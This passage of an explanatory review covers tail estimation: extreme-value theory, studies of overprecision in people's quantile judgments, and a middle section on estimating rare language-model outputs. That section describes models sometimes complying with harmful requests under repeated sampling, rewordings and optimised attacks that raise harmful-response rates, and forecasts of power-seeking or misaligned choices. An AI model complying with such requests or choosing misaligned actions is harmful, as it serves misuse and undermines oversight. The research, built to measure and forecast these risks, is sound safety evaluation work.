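The extrapolation therefore depends on a parameter that can be estimated only from the extreme observations. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls the number of these observations the effective sample size, which is much smaller than the full sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the large-sample standard error of the estimated shape *ξ* as (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of observations above the threshold.

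In the worked example, an analyst with 2,000 observations would have 100 above the threshold. If the true shape is 0.2, the standard error is 0.12, and a 95% interval for the shape runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, which covers every column of the table. Errors in the estimated scale partly offset errors in the shape, so the return level is somewhat less uncertain than the table indicates. Zhou calculates that an analyst needs at least 1,570 exceedances in each of two light-tailed datasets to detect a difference of 0.1 between their shapes, or about 31,400 observations in each if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

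Zhou also shows how easily analysts can misread estimated shapes. He generated responses from four openly available language models to 30,000 prompts and had a classifier score the toxicity of each response. He wanted to know whether the shape of the tail could distinguish models that had similar average toxicity and were similarly toxic in their worst tenth of responses. Three misleading results appeared along the way:

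- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard test of fit had detected no problem in the pilot.
- The full data seemed to show very heavy tails, with shapes between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95th percentile. But the classifier's scores cannot exceed 1, and many toxic responses scored just below that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to an unlimited scale and used the 99th percentile as the threshold, the shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0.
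- When he tried five thresholds, two models appeared to differ at one of them but not at the other four.

No pair of models passed all of Zhou's checks, but only one pair was similar enough in the other respects for a fair comparison. The study is therefore weak evidence that the shape never adds anything.

The choice of threshold matters because both theorems describe a limit. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a lower threshold leaves more observations, but the generalized Pareto distribution may not fit them well. The storm example with *σ* = 1.5 shows how slowly the fit can improve. The limiting shape for a log-normal distribution is 0, but its tail behaves as if the shape were about 0.52 near the 95th percentile and still about 0.26 near the 1-in-a-million level. An analyst who matched the tail perfectly at the 95th percentile and extrapolated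 from there would overestimate the 1-in-1,000 damage by about 19% and put the 1-in-100,000 damage at more than twice its true value.

### What happens when conditions change

The basic theorems also assume that observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) lists this assumption among the theory's main restrictions, along with its focus on one variable at a time. Clustered extremes are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent extremes would.

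A changing distribution is a worse problem, because small changes have large effects in the tail. In the worked example with a shape of 0.2, if every outcome becomes 20% larger, the old 1-in-1,000 value of 21.9 becomes roughly a 1-in-400 value. A record that mixes old and new conditions then gives a return level that is too low for the future, and it may take decades of annual data to notice. Engineers face this problem when they estimate a 100-year flood from a shorter river record.

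Analysts can let the parameters vary with time or with another variable, such as temperature. But they must then estimate the trend from the same few extremes and assume it will continue.

### Estimating the probability of rare model outputs

Developers of language models also have to extrapolate. They may test a model on thousands or millions of inputs, while users send it billions. If one input in a hundred million causes a serious failure, a million test inputs will probably include no such input, but ten billion inputs from users will include about a hundred.

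In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center set up an early benchmark for this problem. They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random input. For each combination, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs and measured how often each token (a word or word fragment) was the model's top choice for the next token. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

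Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the output more likely, then reweights the results to correct for this choice. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output.

The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by the better of the two extrapolation methods. The other, simpler extrapolation method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, so the mean and standard deviation of ordinary behaviour were a poor guide to rare behaviour.

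This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score gives a penalty of about 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and about 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and is undefined for an estimate of zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion output should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

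*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the same benchmark with a score that accepts estimates of zero without adjustment. The importance sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. The better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu added a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive one-in-ten events.

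When over- and underestimates by the same factor carried about equal penalties, the new method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with the extrapolation method on the third. When underestimates carried much heavier penalties, the extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. A cautious safety auditor and a developer worried about false alarms could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

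Both studies concern single tokens and random inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examined complete responses to 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark. Models often choose their words partly at random, so a model may occasionally comply with a request it usually refuses. One model with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always gave its most likely response, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the team sampled 10,000 responses to each.

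To avoid so much sampling, the team drew responses from an altered version of each model that misbehaved more often, then reweighted them. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. However, rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

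Other methods published in 2026 aim to produce estimates with less computation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event, so they don't need an altered model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) replaces sampling with direct calculation, but so far only for simple, untrained networks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as still at an early stage.

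### Forecasting the riskiest queries at deployment

A developer may also want to know how risky the worst of a very large number of queries will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory to forecast this from a small test set. They first measured each test query's risk, the probability *p* that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even if no test query causes a failure.

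They then convert each risk to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. If the tail of the scores is roughly exponential, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line and extend it to the number of queries expected at deployment.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−12, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. A tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the forecast is 10^−3 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.5, or about 3%, for 100,000. So a behaviour that testers would almost never see could become fairly likely for the worst query at deployment.

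Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. In most tests they used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For their baseline, they assumed a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

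| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Baseline using all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous information | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

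Ten extreme scores gave better forecasts than the mean and standard deviation of up to 1,000 scores. This is good evidence that a forecast of the tail should use data near the tail. The study did not compare tails with medians, so it does not show that tails are easier to estimate. The errors were also large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so most of their errors overestimated the risk.

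The test and deployment queries in these experiments came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and defined the risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

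Their analysis divides the error into three parts. The first is random variation in the highest test scores, which tends to make forecasts slightly too high when the line uses ten scores. This may help explain why most errors in the earlier study were overestimates. The second is curvature, which makes the straight line too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third comes from rare kinds of query that the test set happens to lack. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The highest scores in a test set with no attacks come only from ordinary prompts, so no method of extending the line can reliably predict the attacks.

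Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and many of its queries were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the smaller set.

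Forecasts become even less reliable if users' behaviour changes after testing. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and deployment prompts from the other types, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases at a large enough scale.

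The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. In the attack experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest risk. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the real toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the training requires large samples of the kinds of input expected at deployment, which a developer won't have for a form of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

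## Laboratory tests of people's extreme and central quantiles

People who estimate a 95th percentile by judgment usually have no sample to calculate it from. Their errors can come from how they remember and reason as well as from a shortage of extreme cases, so statistical theory alone can't predict the size of those errors. Since the late 1960s, researchers have measured these errors by asking people for quantiles of quantities whose true values were already known or soon would be.

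### The fractile method

Most of these experiments use the fractile method. For each question, the respondent states the median, then the quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles), then two extreme quantiles, often the 1st and 99th percentiles.

A classroom exercise, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, applies the method to baseball salaries. Students learn that the median Boston Red Sox player earned $1 million in 1998, then give their 25th and 75th percentile estimates of the team's median salary in 2008. A student who answers $1.5 million and $3 million thinks there is a 50% chance that the 2008 median lies between them.

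After many questions, the researcher counts how often the true value fell outside the quartiles and how often it fell outside the extreme quantiles. Researchers call the second kind of miss a surprise. For a calibrated respondent, 50% of true values fall outside the quartiles and 2% fall outside the 1st and 99th percentiles. Most researchers have combined the misses at the two ends, which limits what their results can show about upper quantiles.

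### Alpert and Raiffa's experiments

The experiments that began this line of research are those of Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as an unpublished draft from 1969. Their participants were mostly students on Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. In the first experiment, everyone stated a median and quartiles, but four subgroups received different instructions for the extremes. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, give the results:

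| Extremes requested | True values outside if calibrated | True values actually outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | not defined | 38% |

Students who were asked for far more extreme quantiles had almost as many surprises. Surprises were 23 times as frequent as they should have been in the first subgroup and 200 times as frequent in the second. Even when students gave the minimum and maximum values they considered possible, the true value fell outside that range nearly half the time.

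The quartiles were also too close together. Twice as many true values fell outside them as inside, according to a passage from the draft quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a statistics blog post. Alpert and Raiffa added that telling people to spread out their quartiles would not be enough, because the error varied widely between questions and between individuals.

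They then tried feedback with three more groups. Students answered ten questions, received a long report explaining their results, and were urged to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" before answering ten new questions. The table shows the results alongside those of other early experiments in the review.

| Participants | Stage | Outside the quartiles (50% if calibrated) | Outside the 1st and 99th percentiles (2% if calibrated) |
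|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, groups 2 and 3 | Before feedback | 67% | 39% |
| | After feedback | 56% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, group 4 | Before feedback | 64% | 21% |
| | After feedback | 57% | 9% |
| Hession and McCarthy, 37 graduate students | No feedback | 75% | 47% |
| Selvidge, questions about the respondents themselves | No feedback | 44% | 10% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, 22 students | First session | 77% | 39% |
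| | Fourth session | 62% | 12% |

Feedback lowered the surprise rate in every case, but the best rate afterward was still 9%, when the correct rate was 2%. Alpert and Raiffa's students answered new questions the second time, so some of the change could reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 1976 and put the typical surprise rate at 20% to 50%.

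### Are the extremes worse calibrated than the centre?

As with single quantiles, the answer depends partly on the measure. The next table gives the error in percentage points and as a ratio. It also gives the factor by which the stated range would have to be widened to contain the right share of true values, assuming that the errors are normally distributed around the stated medians. The blog post uses the same calculation to show that a range containing a third of true values would have to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain half of them.

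| Participants | Points too many: quartiles | Points too many: extremes | Ratio: quartiles | Ratio: extremes | Widening needed: quartiles | Widening needed: extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 2 and 3, before | 17 | 37 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Groups 2 and 3, after | 6 | 21 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Group 4, before | 14 | 19 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Group 4, after | 7 | 7 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
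| Hession and McCarthy | 25 | 45 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Selvidge | −6 | 8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, first session | 27 | 37 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, fourth session | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Errors are much larger at the extremes by ratio in every row, and usually larger in percentage points. In percentage points, however, group 4 ended with equal errors, and Schaefer and Borcherding's students ended with a slightly larger error at the quartiles.

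Both measures have higher limits for the extremes than for the quartiles. At most 100% of true values can fall outside either range, so the ratio can reach only 2 for the quartiles but 50 for the extremes, and the difference in percentage points can reach 50 and 98 respectively. The widening factor has no such limits, and it is still worse for the extremes in every row, though the gap is much smaller than in the ratios. Selvidge's students set their quartiles slightly too far apart but their extremes too close together, so their good calibration near the centre did not carry over to the tail.

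Frequent surprises, meaning true values outside a person's 1st to 99th percentile range, don't show that people are especially bad at imagining extremes. Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to a few students' medians and quartiles for questions about proportions, then replaced the students' own 1st and 99th percentiles with those of the curve. This did not reduce the number of surprises, so the students' extremes were about as good as their quartiles implied. Surprises could still be more common than a normal distribution predicts because the counts combine people and questions with very different errors. Some answers may be nearly calibrated while others are so wrong that they miss even a fairly wide range.

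The size of the error matters more than its cause to anyone using the stated numbers. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried about a $3 million study of nuclear power safety. At each level of its analysis, the study described failure rates by log-normal distributions with stated 5th and 95th percentiles. If experts had set these percentiles too close together at several levels, the errors would compound.

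### Medians and the two tails

These counts do not test the median, because a group could produce any row of the tables with exactly half of all true values above its medians. The early experiments therefore show that extreme ranges are worse calibrated than central ranges, which is related to, but different from, the claim that 95th percentiles are worse calibrated than medians.

They also leave open whether upper quantiles fail more often than lower ones, as they might on skewed quantities. Suppose the storm forecaster's correct distribution has a median of 10 and a log standard deviation of 1, but she sets her range by adding 8 to the median and subtracting 8 from it, which gives 2 to 18. About 28% of outcomes will be above 18 and only about 5% below 2. If she had multiplied and divided the median by the same factor instead, the two ends would fail equally often.

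*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports an experiment on ways of improving people's estimates. Participants gave lower and upper limits that should have contained 90% of true values but contained only about 30% to 35%. In most of the misses, the estimate and both limits were too high. More than roughly a third of true values therefore fell below the lower limit, compared with the 5% expected if the risk of a miss were split equally between the two limits. The scale had a fixed lower end but no upper end, which left much more room to guess too high than too low. The misses at the lower limit therefore came largely from guesses that were too high, and wider intervals would have only partly fixed the problem.

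Participants' estimates were also worse at the lower end in an early experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 28 people forecast temperature and rainfall. A quarter of outcomes fell below the 7th percentile of their combined distributions and a quarter fell above the 79th, which is 18 percentage points more than expected in the lower tail and 4 more in the upper tail. Neither experiment is good evidence about upper quantiles in general, because the direction of the misses depends on whether people happen to guess too high or too low on the chosen questions.

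### What knowledge of a subject changes

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the quantities they were estimating. If ignorance alone caused overprecision, people who know a subject well should be better calibrated. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. This design separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

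Half of the 40 questions asked for percentages, such as the share of students who were graduates, and half asked for quantities, such as IBM's revenue. Participants gave a low and a high value for each and were told to expect about four misses. Their 90% intervals contained the true value 41% of the time for percentages and 39% for quantities. About 60% of true values fell outside the intervals, six times the intended 10%. Assuming a normal distribution, the intervals would have needed to be about three times as wide to contain 90% of them.

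McKenzie and colleagues measured the width of each interval and the distance from its midpoint to the true value to find out what knowledge changed. For percentages, the experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which by itself should have made their intervals contain it more often. But their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

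The cancellation did not occur for quantities. The experts' intervals were again better centred, but they were no narrower than the novices', and the experts' hit rate was 43%, against 36% for the novices. The researchers suspect this was an exception caused by the size of the numbers. The true values for the IT quantities averaged more than 27 billion, and the students may have found it hard to state wide enough intervals on that scale. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

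Knowledge made the centre of the forecast more accurate on both kinds of question but did little for the calibration of the interval. The better-informed of two advisers is therefore likely to have the better best guess, but their 90% interval does not necessarily deserve more trust. People tend to assume that it does. When the team asked 136 other students to predict the results for percentages, the students expected experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time and novices' about 48%. Their prediction was nearly right for novices but far too high for experts.

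The experts in this experiment knew the subject but did not make such estimates for a living, so the result doesn't cover forecasters who get regular practice and feedback. People also have some sense of how much they know. In several experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, respondents' distributions were too narrow on average, but they were wider on questions where the medians turned out to be further from the truth.

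### Why people state ranges that are too narrow

One explanation is anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974. A person asked for quantiles of an unknown quantity first makes a best guess, then adjusts up and down from it. If the person adjusts too little, both the quartiles and the extremes end up too close to the best guess.

The evidence for anchoring is mixed. Anchoring seems to predict that people will do worse if they state the middle of the distribution first, because that fixes the best guess in their minds. Selvidge found the reverse. Surprises were 8% when students gave the median and quartiles before the extremes, and 16% when they gave the extremes first. A small experiment by Pitz is more favourable to anchoring. Six people stated two values dividing the possible answers into three regions that they considered equally likely, and a few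 days later chose between bets on those regions. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle region, although they had judged it no more likely than the others, and in Pitz's other experiments the middle region usually contained too few true values. Pitz concluded that the best guess had too much influence on their choices.

A second explanation, whose main proponents are Juslin, Winman and Hansson, is that people rely on a small sample of examples from memory. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating human judgment, builds the same idea into a model. In the model, a person asked for an interval around Finland's population draws a fixed number of possible values from a mental distribution, then bases the interval on them. The interval is too narrow even though the mental distribution is sound, because a few draws cover a narrower range than the full distribution.

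If someone recalls *n* independent examples from the correct distribution, a new case will fall between the lowest and highest with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). This is 67% with five examples, and it takes 19 to reach 90%. Suppose a person with five examples uses the lowest and highest as extremes and the second and fourth as quartiles. Then 67% of true values will fall outside the quartiles and 33% outside the extremes. In Alpert and Raiffa's second and third groups, before feedback, 67% fell outside the quartiles and 39% outside the extremes.

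That match is only weak evidence, because five was chosen to fit the data. The explanation also makes the more distinctive prediction that people should be much better at evaluating ranges than at producing them. When someone judges a range chosen by another person, the share of remembered examples inside it will be right on average, even if there are only a few examples. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which develops a general model of judgment from samples, reports that in three earlier studies people's own intervals were far too narrow, but their evaluations of given intervals were well calibrated. Anchoring on a best guess does not obviously predict good calibration on given intervals.

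A third explanation is that people prefer to give informative answers. Following Yaniv and Foster, McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second interval contains the price, but many people would still find the first more useful. People can see immediately whether an interval is narrow, but they need many outcomes to tell whether someone's intervals are calibrated. They therefore get much more practice at being informative than at being calibrated.

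The best evidence for this explanation is that people pay little attention to the level of confidence requested. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, software developers in a study by Teigen and Jørgensen gave equally wide intervals for the duration of their tasks whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Alpert and Raiffa's subgroups similarly missed about as often with 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles as with 1st and 99th. People also do not fully believe their own intervals. McKenzie and colleagues report that when people are asked how many of their intervals contain the truth, their answer usually falls between their stated confidence and their actual hit rate.

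This last finding suggests that a preference for informative answers is only part of the cause. If people were knowingly giving up coverage to be more useful, they should know their hit rate, but they still overestimate it. Hession and McCarthy found another sign of real overconfidence when they urged their students to check that the quartiles contained half of the probability. Most of the students who reconsidered narrowed their ranges, apparently because they thought them too wide, although only a quarter of the true values fell inside the final ranges.

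The three explanations are compatible, but they suggest different ways to get a good 95th percentile from people. If the problem is that people remember too few examples, the remedy is to give them more cases. If the problem is that they prefer to give informative answers, explaining more clearly what a 95th percentile is for may help more.

### How much is an artefact of the questions?

Some critics reply that overprecision reflects the experiments more than the people in them. People who evaluate given ranges are better calibrated, which supports part of this objection, since the same beliefs can look well or badly calibrated depending on how the question is put. Critics also argue that researchers may choose questions because the answers are surprising, and that no one could be calibrated on a set of trick questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that a small set is especially risky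 because one misleading question counts against every participant who answers it. Alpert and Raiffa's 1,670 distributions in groups 2 and 3 came from only ten questions at each stage, so they are far from 1,670 independent tests.

People's calibration at the centre of their distributions depends on the questions. Pitz asked people for the middle third of their distributions, which contained 23% of the true values for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. Calibrated answers would have contained 33%, so people were overprecise about countries and underprecise about ages. A more recent experiment, *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, also found quartiles that were too far apart. The range between them contained 66% of the true values when participants predicted the number on a bingo ball and 69% when they guessed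 weights, compared with 50% for calibrated answers.

Errors in the tails have proved harder to remove by changing the questions than errors at the centre. Like Selvidge's questions, two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten asked about the respondents themselves, such as how many preferred bourbon to Scotch. On these two, the range between the quartiles contained 58% of true values, slightly more than the correct 50%, so the overprecision at the centre was gone. But 17% of true values were still surprises, more than eight times the correct rate.

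Random error in people's answers is another possible artefact, and the blog post cites a 1994 paper by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu on its role. Suppose a person's private beliefs are perfectly calibrated, but each range they state is shifted up or down at random, typically by half the standard deviation of those beliefs. The share of true values outside the quartiles rises only from 50% to about 55%, while the share outside the 1st and 99th percentiles nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.7%. Careless answers therefore affect tail quantiles more if errors are measured as ratios. But the shifts would typically have to be about two and a half standard deviations to produce a surprise rate of 39%, so this kind of carelessness can't be the main cause of that rate.

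The results of an experiment by Brown are also hard to attribute to trick questions or ignorance. He asked 31 people about 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index at the end of 1970, and gave them extensive historical data for each. The true value still fell outside their 1st to 99th percentile range 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, participants could have avoided this by using the lowest and highest values in the data as their 1st and 99th percentiles. The other three quantities had risen or fallen steadily, and their true values were close to a simple continuation of the trend.

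## Ways of asking that change calibration

Brown's participants had good data and still set their extremes too close together, so giving people more information may not be enough. Researchers have also tried asking for the same beliefs in different ways. Some of these experiments test whether a format produces better tail quantiles, and a few test whether thinking about the tails improves the best guess.

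A higher hit rate can come from better-placed intervals or from wider ones. Widening is an improvement when people's intervals are too narrow, but an analyst could get much the same effect by stretching everyone's answers afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues measured interval width and the distance from the midpoint to the truth, which help to distinguish better placement from greater width.

### Asking for each end separately

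The simplest change is to ask for the two ends of a range in separate questions. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, used questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. In one format, people gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. In another, they gave one number that they were 90% sure was below the answer and, separately, one that they were 90% sure was above it. The two formats should produce the same interval if people split the risk of a miss equally between the two ends. But the ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, and the intervals between the separate limits contained it 57% of the time, according to a blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern.

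If errors are normally distributed around the midpoints, the ranges were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and those formed from separate limits were about 62% as wide. Splitting the question therefore had roughly the same effect as widening every range by half, but 43% of answers still fell outside, instead of the intended 20%.

Soll and Klayman suggested that people who think about each limit in turn draw on more evidence. They also asked for a median, and the hit rate did not depend on whether it came before, between or after the two limits, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020). A survey designer therefore has little reason to drop the median to protect the tail quantiles.

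In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked one group for a full range, a second for only a lower limit and a third for only an upper limit. The limits from the second and third groups were further apart on average than those from the first. Pairing limits from different people does not explain the difference, because the average width is just the average upper limit minus the average lower limit. But the greater width alone does not show that the upper limit moved, or that it was well calibrated.

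Teigen and Jørgensen also got wider intervals by asking for "improbable" high and low values, which makes people exclude values, but changing the stated confidence level hardly affected the width. This matters for any comparison of tails with the centre, because someone whose intervals contain the truth 60% of the time, whatever level the researcher requests, will look badly overprecise at 90% and slightly underprecise at 50%. Mandel and colleagues report that Budescu and Du found a similar pattern, with 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. Intervals of fairly fixed width can therefore be well calibrated at a moderate level by coincidence.

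### Assigning probabilities to bins

Another approach shows people the whole range of possible answers, divided into bins, and asks for the probability of each bin. Haran, Moore and Morewedge tested this in three experiments in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). To compare the answers with ordinary 90% intervals, they started from the bin each person rated most probable and added neighbouring bins until the total reached 90%, counting only part of the last bin if necessary.

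In the first experiment, 103 residents of Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. In random order, each person gave a 90% interval, separate 5th and 95th percentiles, and probabilities for nine bins from below 40°F to 110°F or above. In the third experiment, 334 people estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected, using 90% intervals for half the questions and ten-year bins for the other half.

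| Question | Format | Hit rate (90% if calibrated) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 90% interval | 74% | 24°F |
| Temperature | 5th and 95th percentiles | 74% | 33°F |
| Temperature | Bins | 88% | 32°F |
| Election years | 90% interval | 54% | 18 years |
| Election years | Bins | 77% | 36 years |

Average interval width can be a poor guide to hit rate. In the temperature results, asking for separate percentiles produced intervals about 40% wider on average than asking for 90% intervals, but no more hits. This was partly because eight people gave extremely wide answers, which raised the average width without improving anyone else's hit rate. Separate limits therefore did not show the advantage they had in Soll and Klayman's experiment, although people started from a much higher hit rate on this easier question.

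Bins did better than separate percentiles, with intervals of about the same width. The midpoints were not significantly closer to the actual temperature, so using bins had not improved people's knowledge of the weather. Haran and colleagues attributed the difference to the bins' limits on extreme answers. The calculation treated the open-ended bins as only 10°F wide, while people who typed in percentiles could enter any temperature.

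For the election years, the gain came from intervals that were twice as wide, not from better midpoints. The interval score can be used to judge whether the extra width was worth it. For a 90% interval, each year by which the truth lies outside adds the same penalty as 20 years of width. The bin intervals were 18 years wider and missed 23 percentage points less often. If the misses were about equally far outside in both formats, the bins would score better as long as that distance averaged more than about four years. That seems likely for guesses spread over a century, but the published averages are not enough to confirm it.

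Bins can also reveal information about the answer, because the researcher chooses the scale. In the second experiment, 116 people forecast temperatures in Washington, DC. Intervals based on the bins contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary 90% intervals. One scale ran from −15°F to 84°F and another from −65°F to 134°F, with an open-ended bin at each end. Both were centred on 34.5°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. People apparently didn't take advantage of this by centring their answers on the scale, since their midpoints were no more accurate than those of the ordinary intervals. But the scale may have shown them how wide a range to consider.

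Finer bins also led to narrower intervals. People who saw twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people who saw ten, but they would have needed to use twice as many to cover the same range of temperatures. A researcher can therefore make people look better calibrated by offering coarser bins.

Haran and colleagues found that people who had already worked with bins gave wider ordinary 90% intervals for election years, averaging 20.8 years compared with 15.6 for people who had not. This is the best evidence that considering the full range changes how people think about later questions. However, the result is only about width, and an increase of a third would be too small to fix intervals that contained the truth only about half of the time.

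### What bins do not fix

The near-perfect result for Pittsburgh temperatures does not seem typical. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked 594 people about randomly chosen US cities, which reduces the risk of trick questions. A typical question was how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. People set a slider for each bin of possible answers to show its relative chance. The researchers then took each person's most likely bin, two most likely bins and so on, and compared the probability the person gave with the share of cases that fell there. Stated probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

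Half of the design concerned the centre of the distribution. Some participants learned the correct median for the city before answering, and their overprecision was about 8 points, against 11 for the rest. They spread their probabilities just as widely but centred them more accurately. Information about the centre improved the calibration of the whole distribution, which is a reason not to treat the median and the tails as competing concerns. However, these participants were told the correct median, which is different from being asked to estimate it.

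The experiment also suggests why people's tails are too thin. Their distributions were about as wide as the actual variation among workers or households, which would have been right for someone who knew the city's figures exactly. Soll and colleagues conclude that people know they are unsure of these figures but do not know how to include that uncertainty in their answers.

Forecasters who leave out their own uncertainty about the median can understate the tail without changing their median. In the storm example, suppose the forecaster correctly believes that damage varies from year to year with a log standard deviation of 1, and her uncertainty about the median has a log standard deviation of 0.75. Her forecast should combine the two, which gives √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 and a 95th percentile of about 78. If she includes only the variation between years, she will state 52, and outcomes will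 exceed it about 9% of the time rather than 5%. Her median is 10 in both cases.

### Letting people choose their confidence level

Since people barely adjust their intervals to the level requested, it may be better to let them state an interval first and rate it afterwards. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a procedure with four steps:

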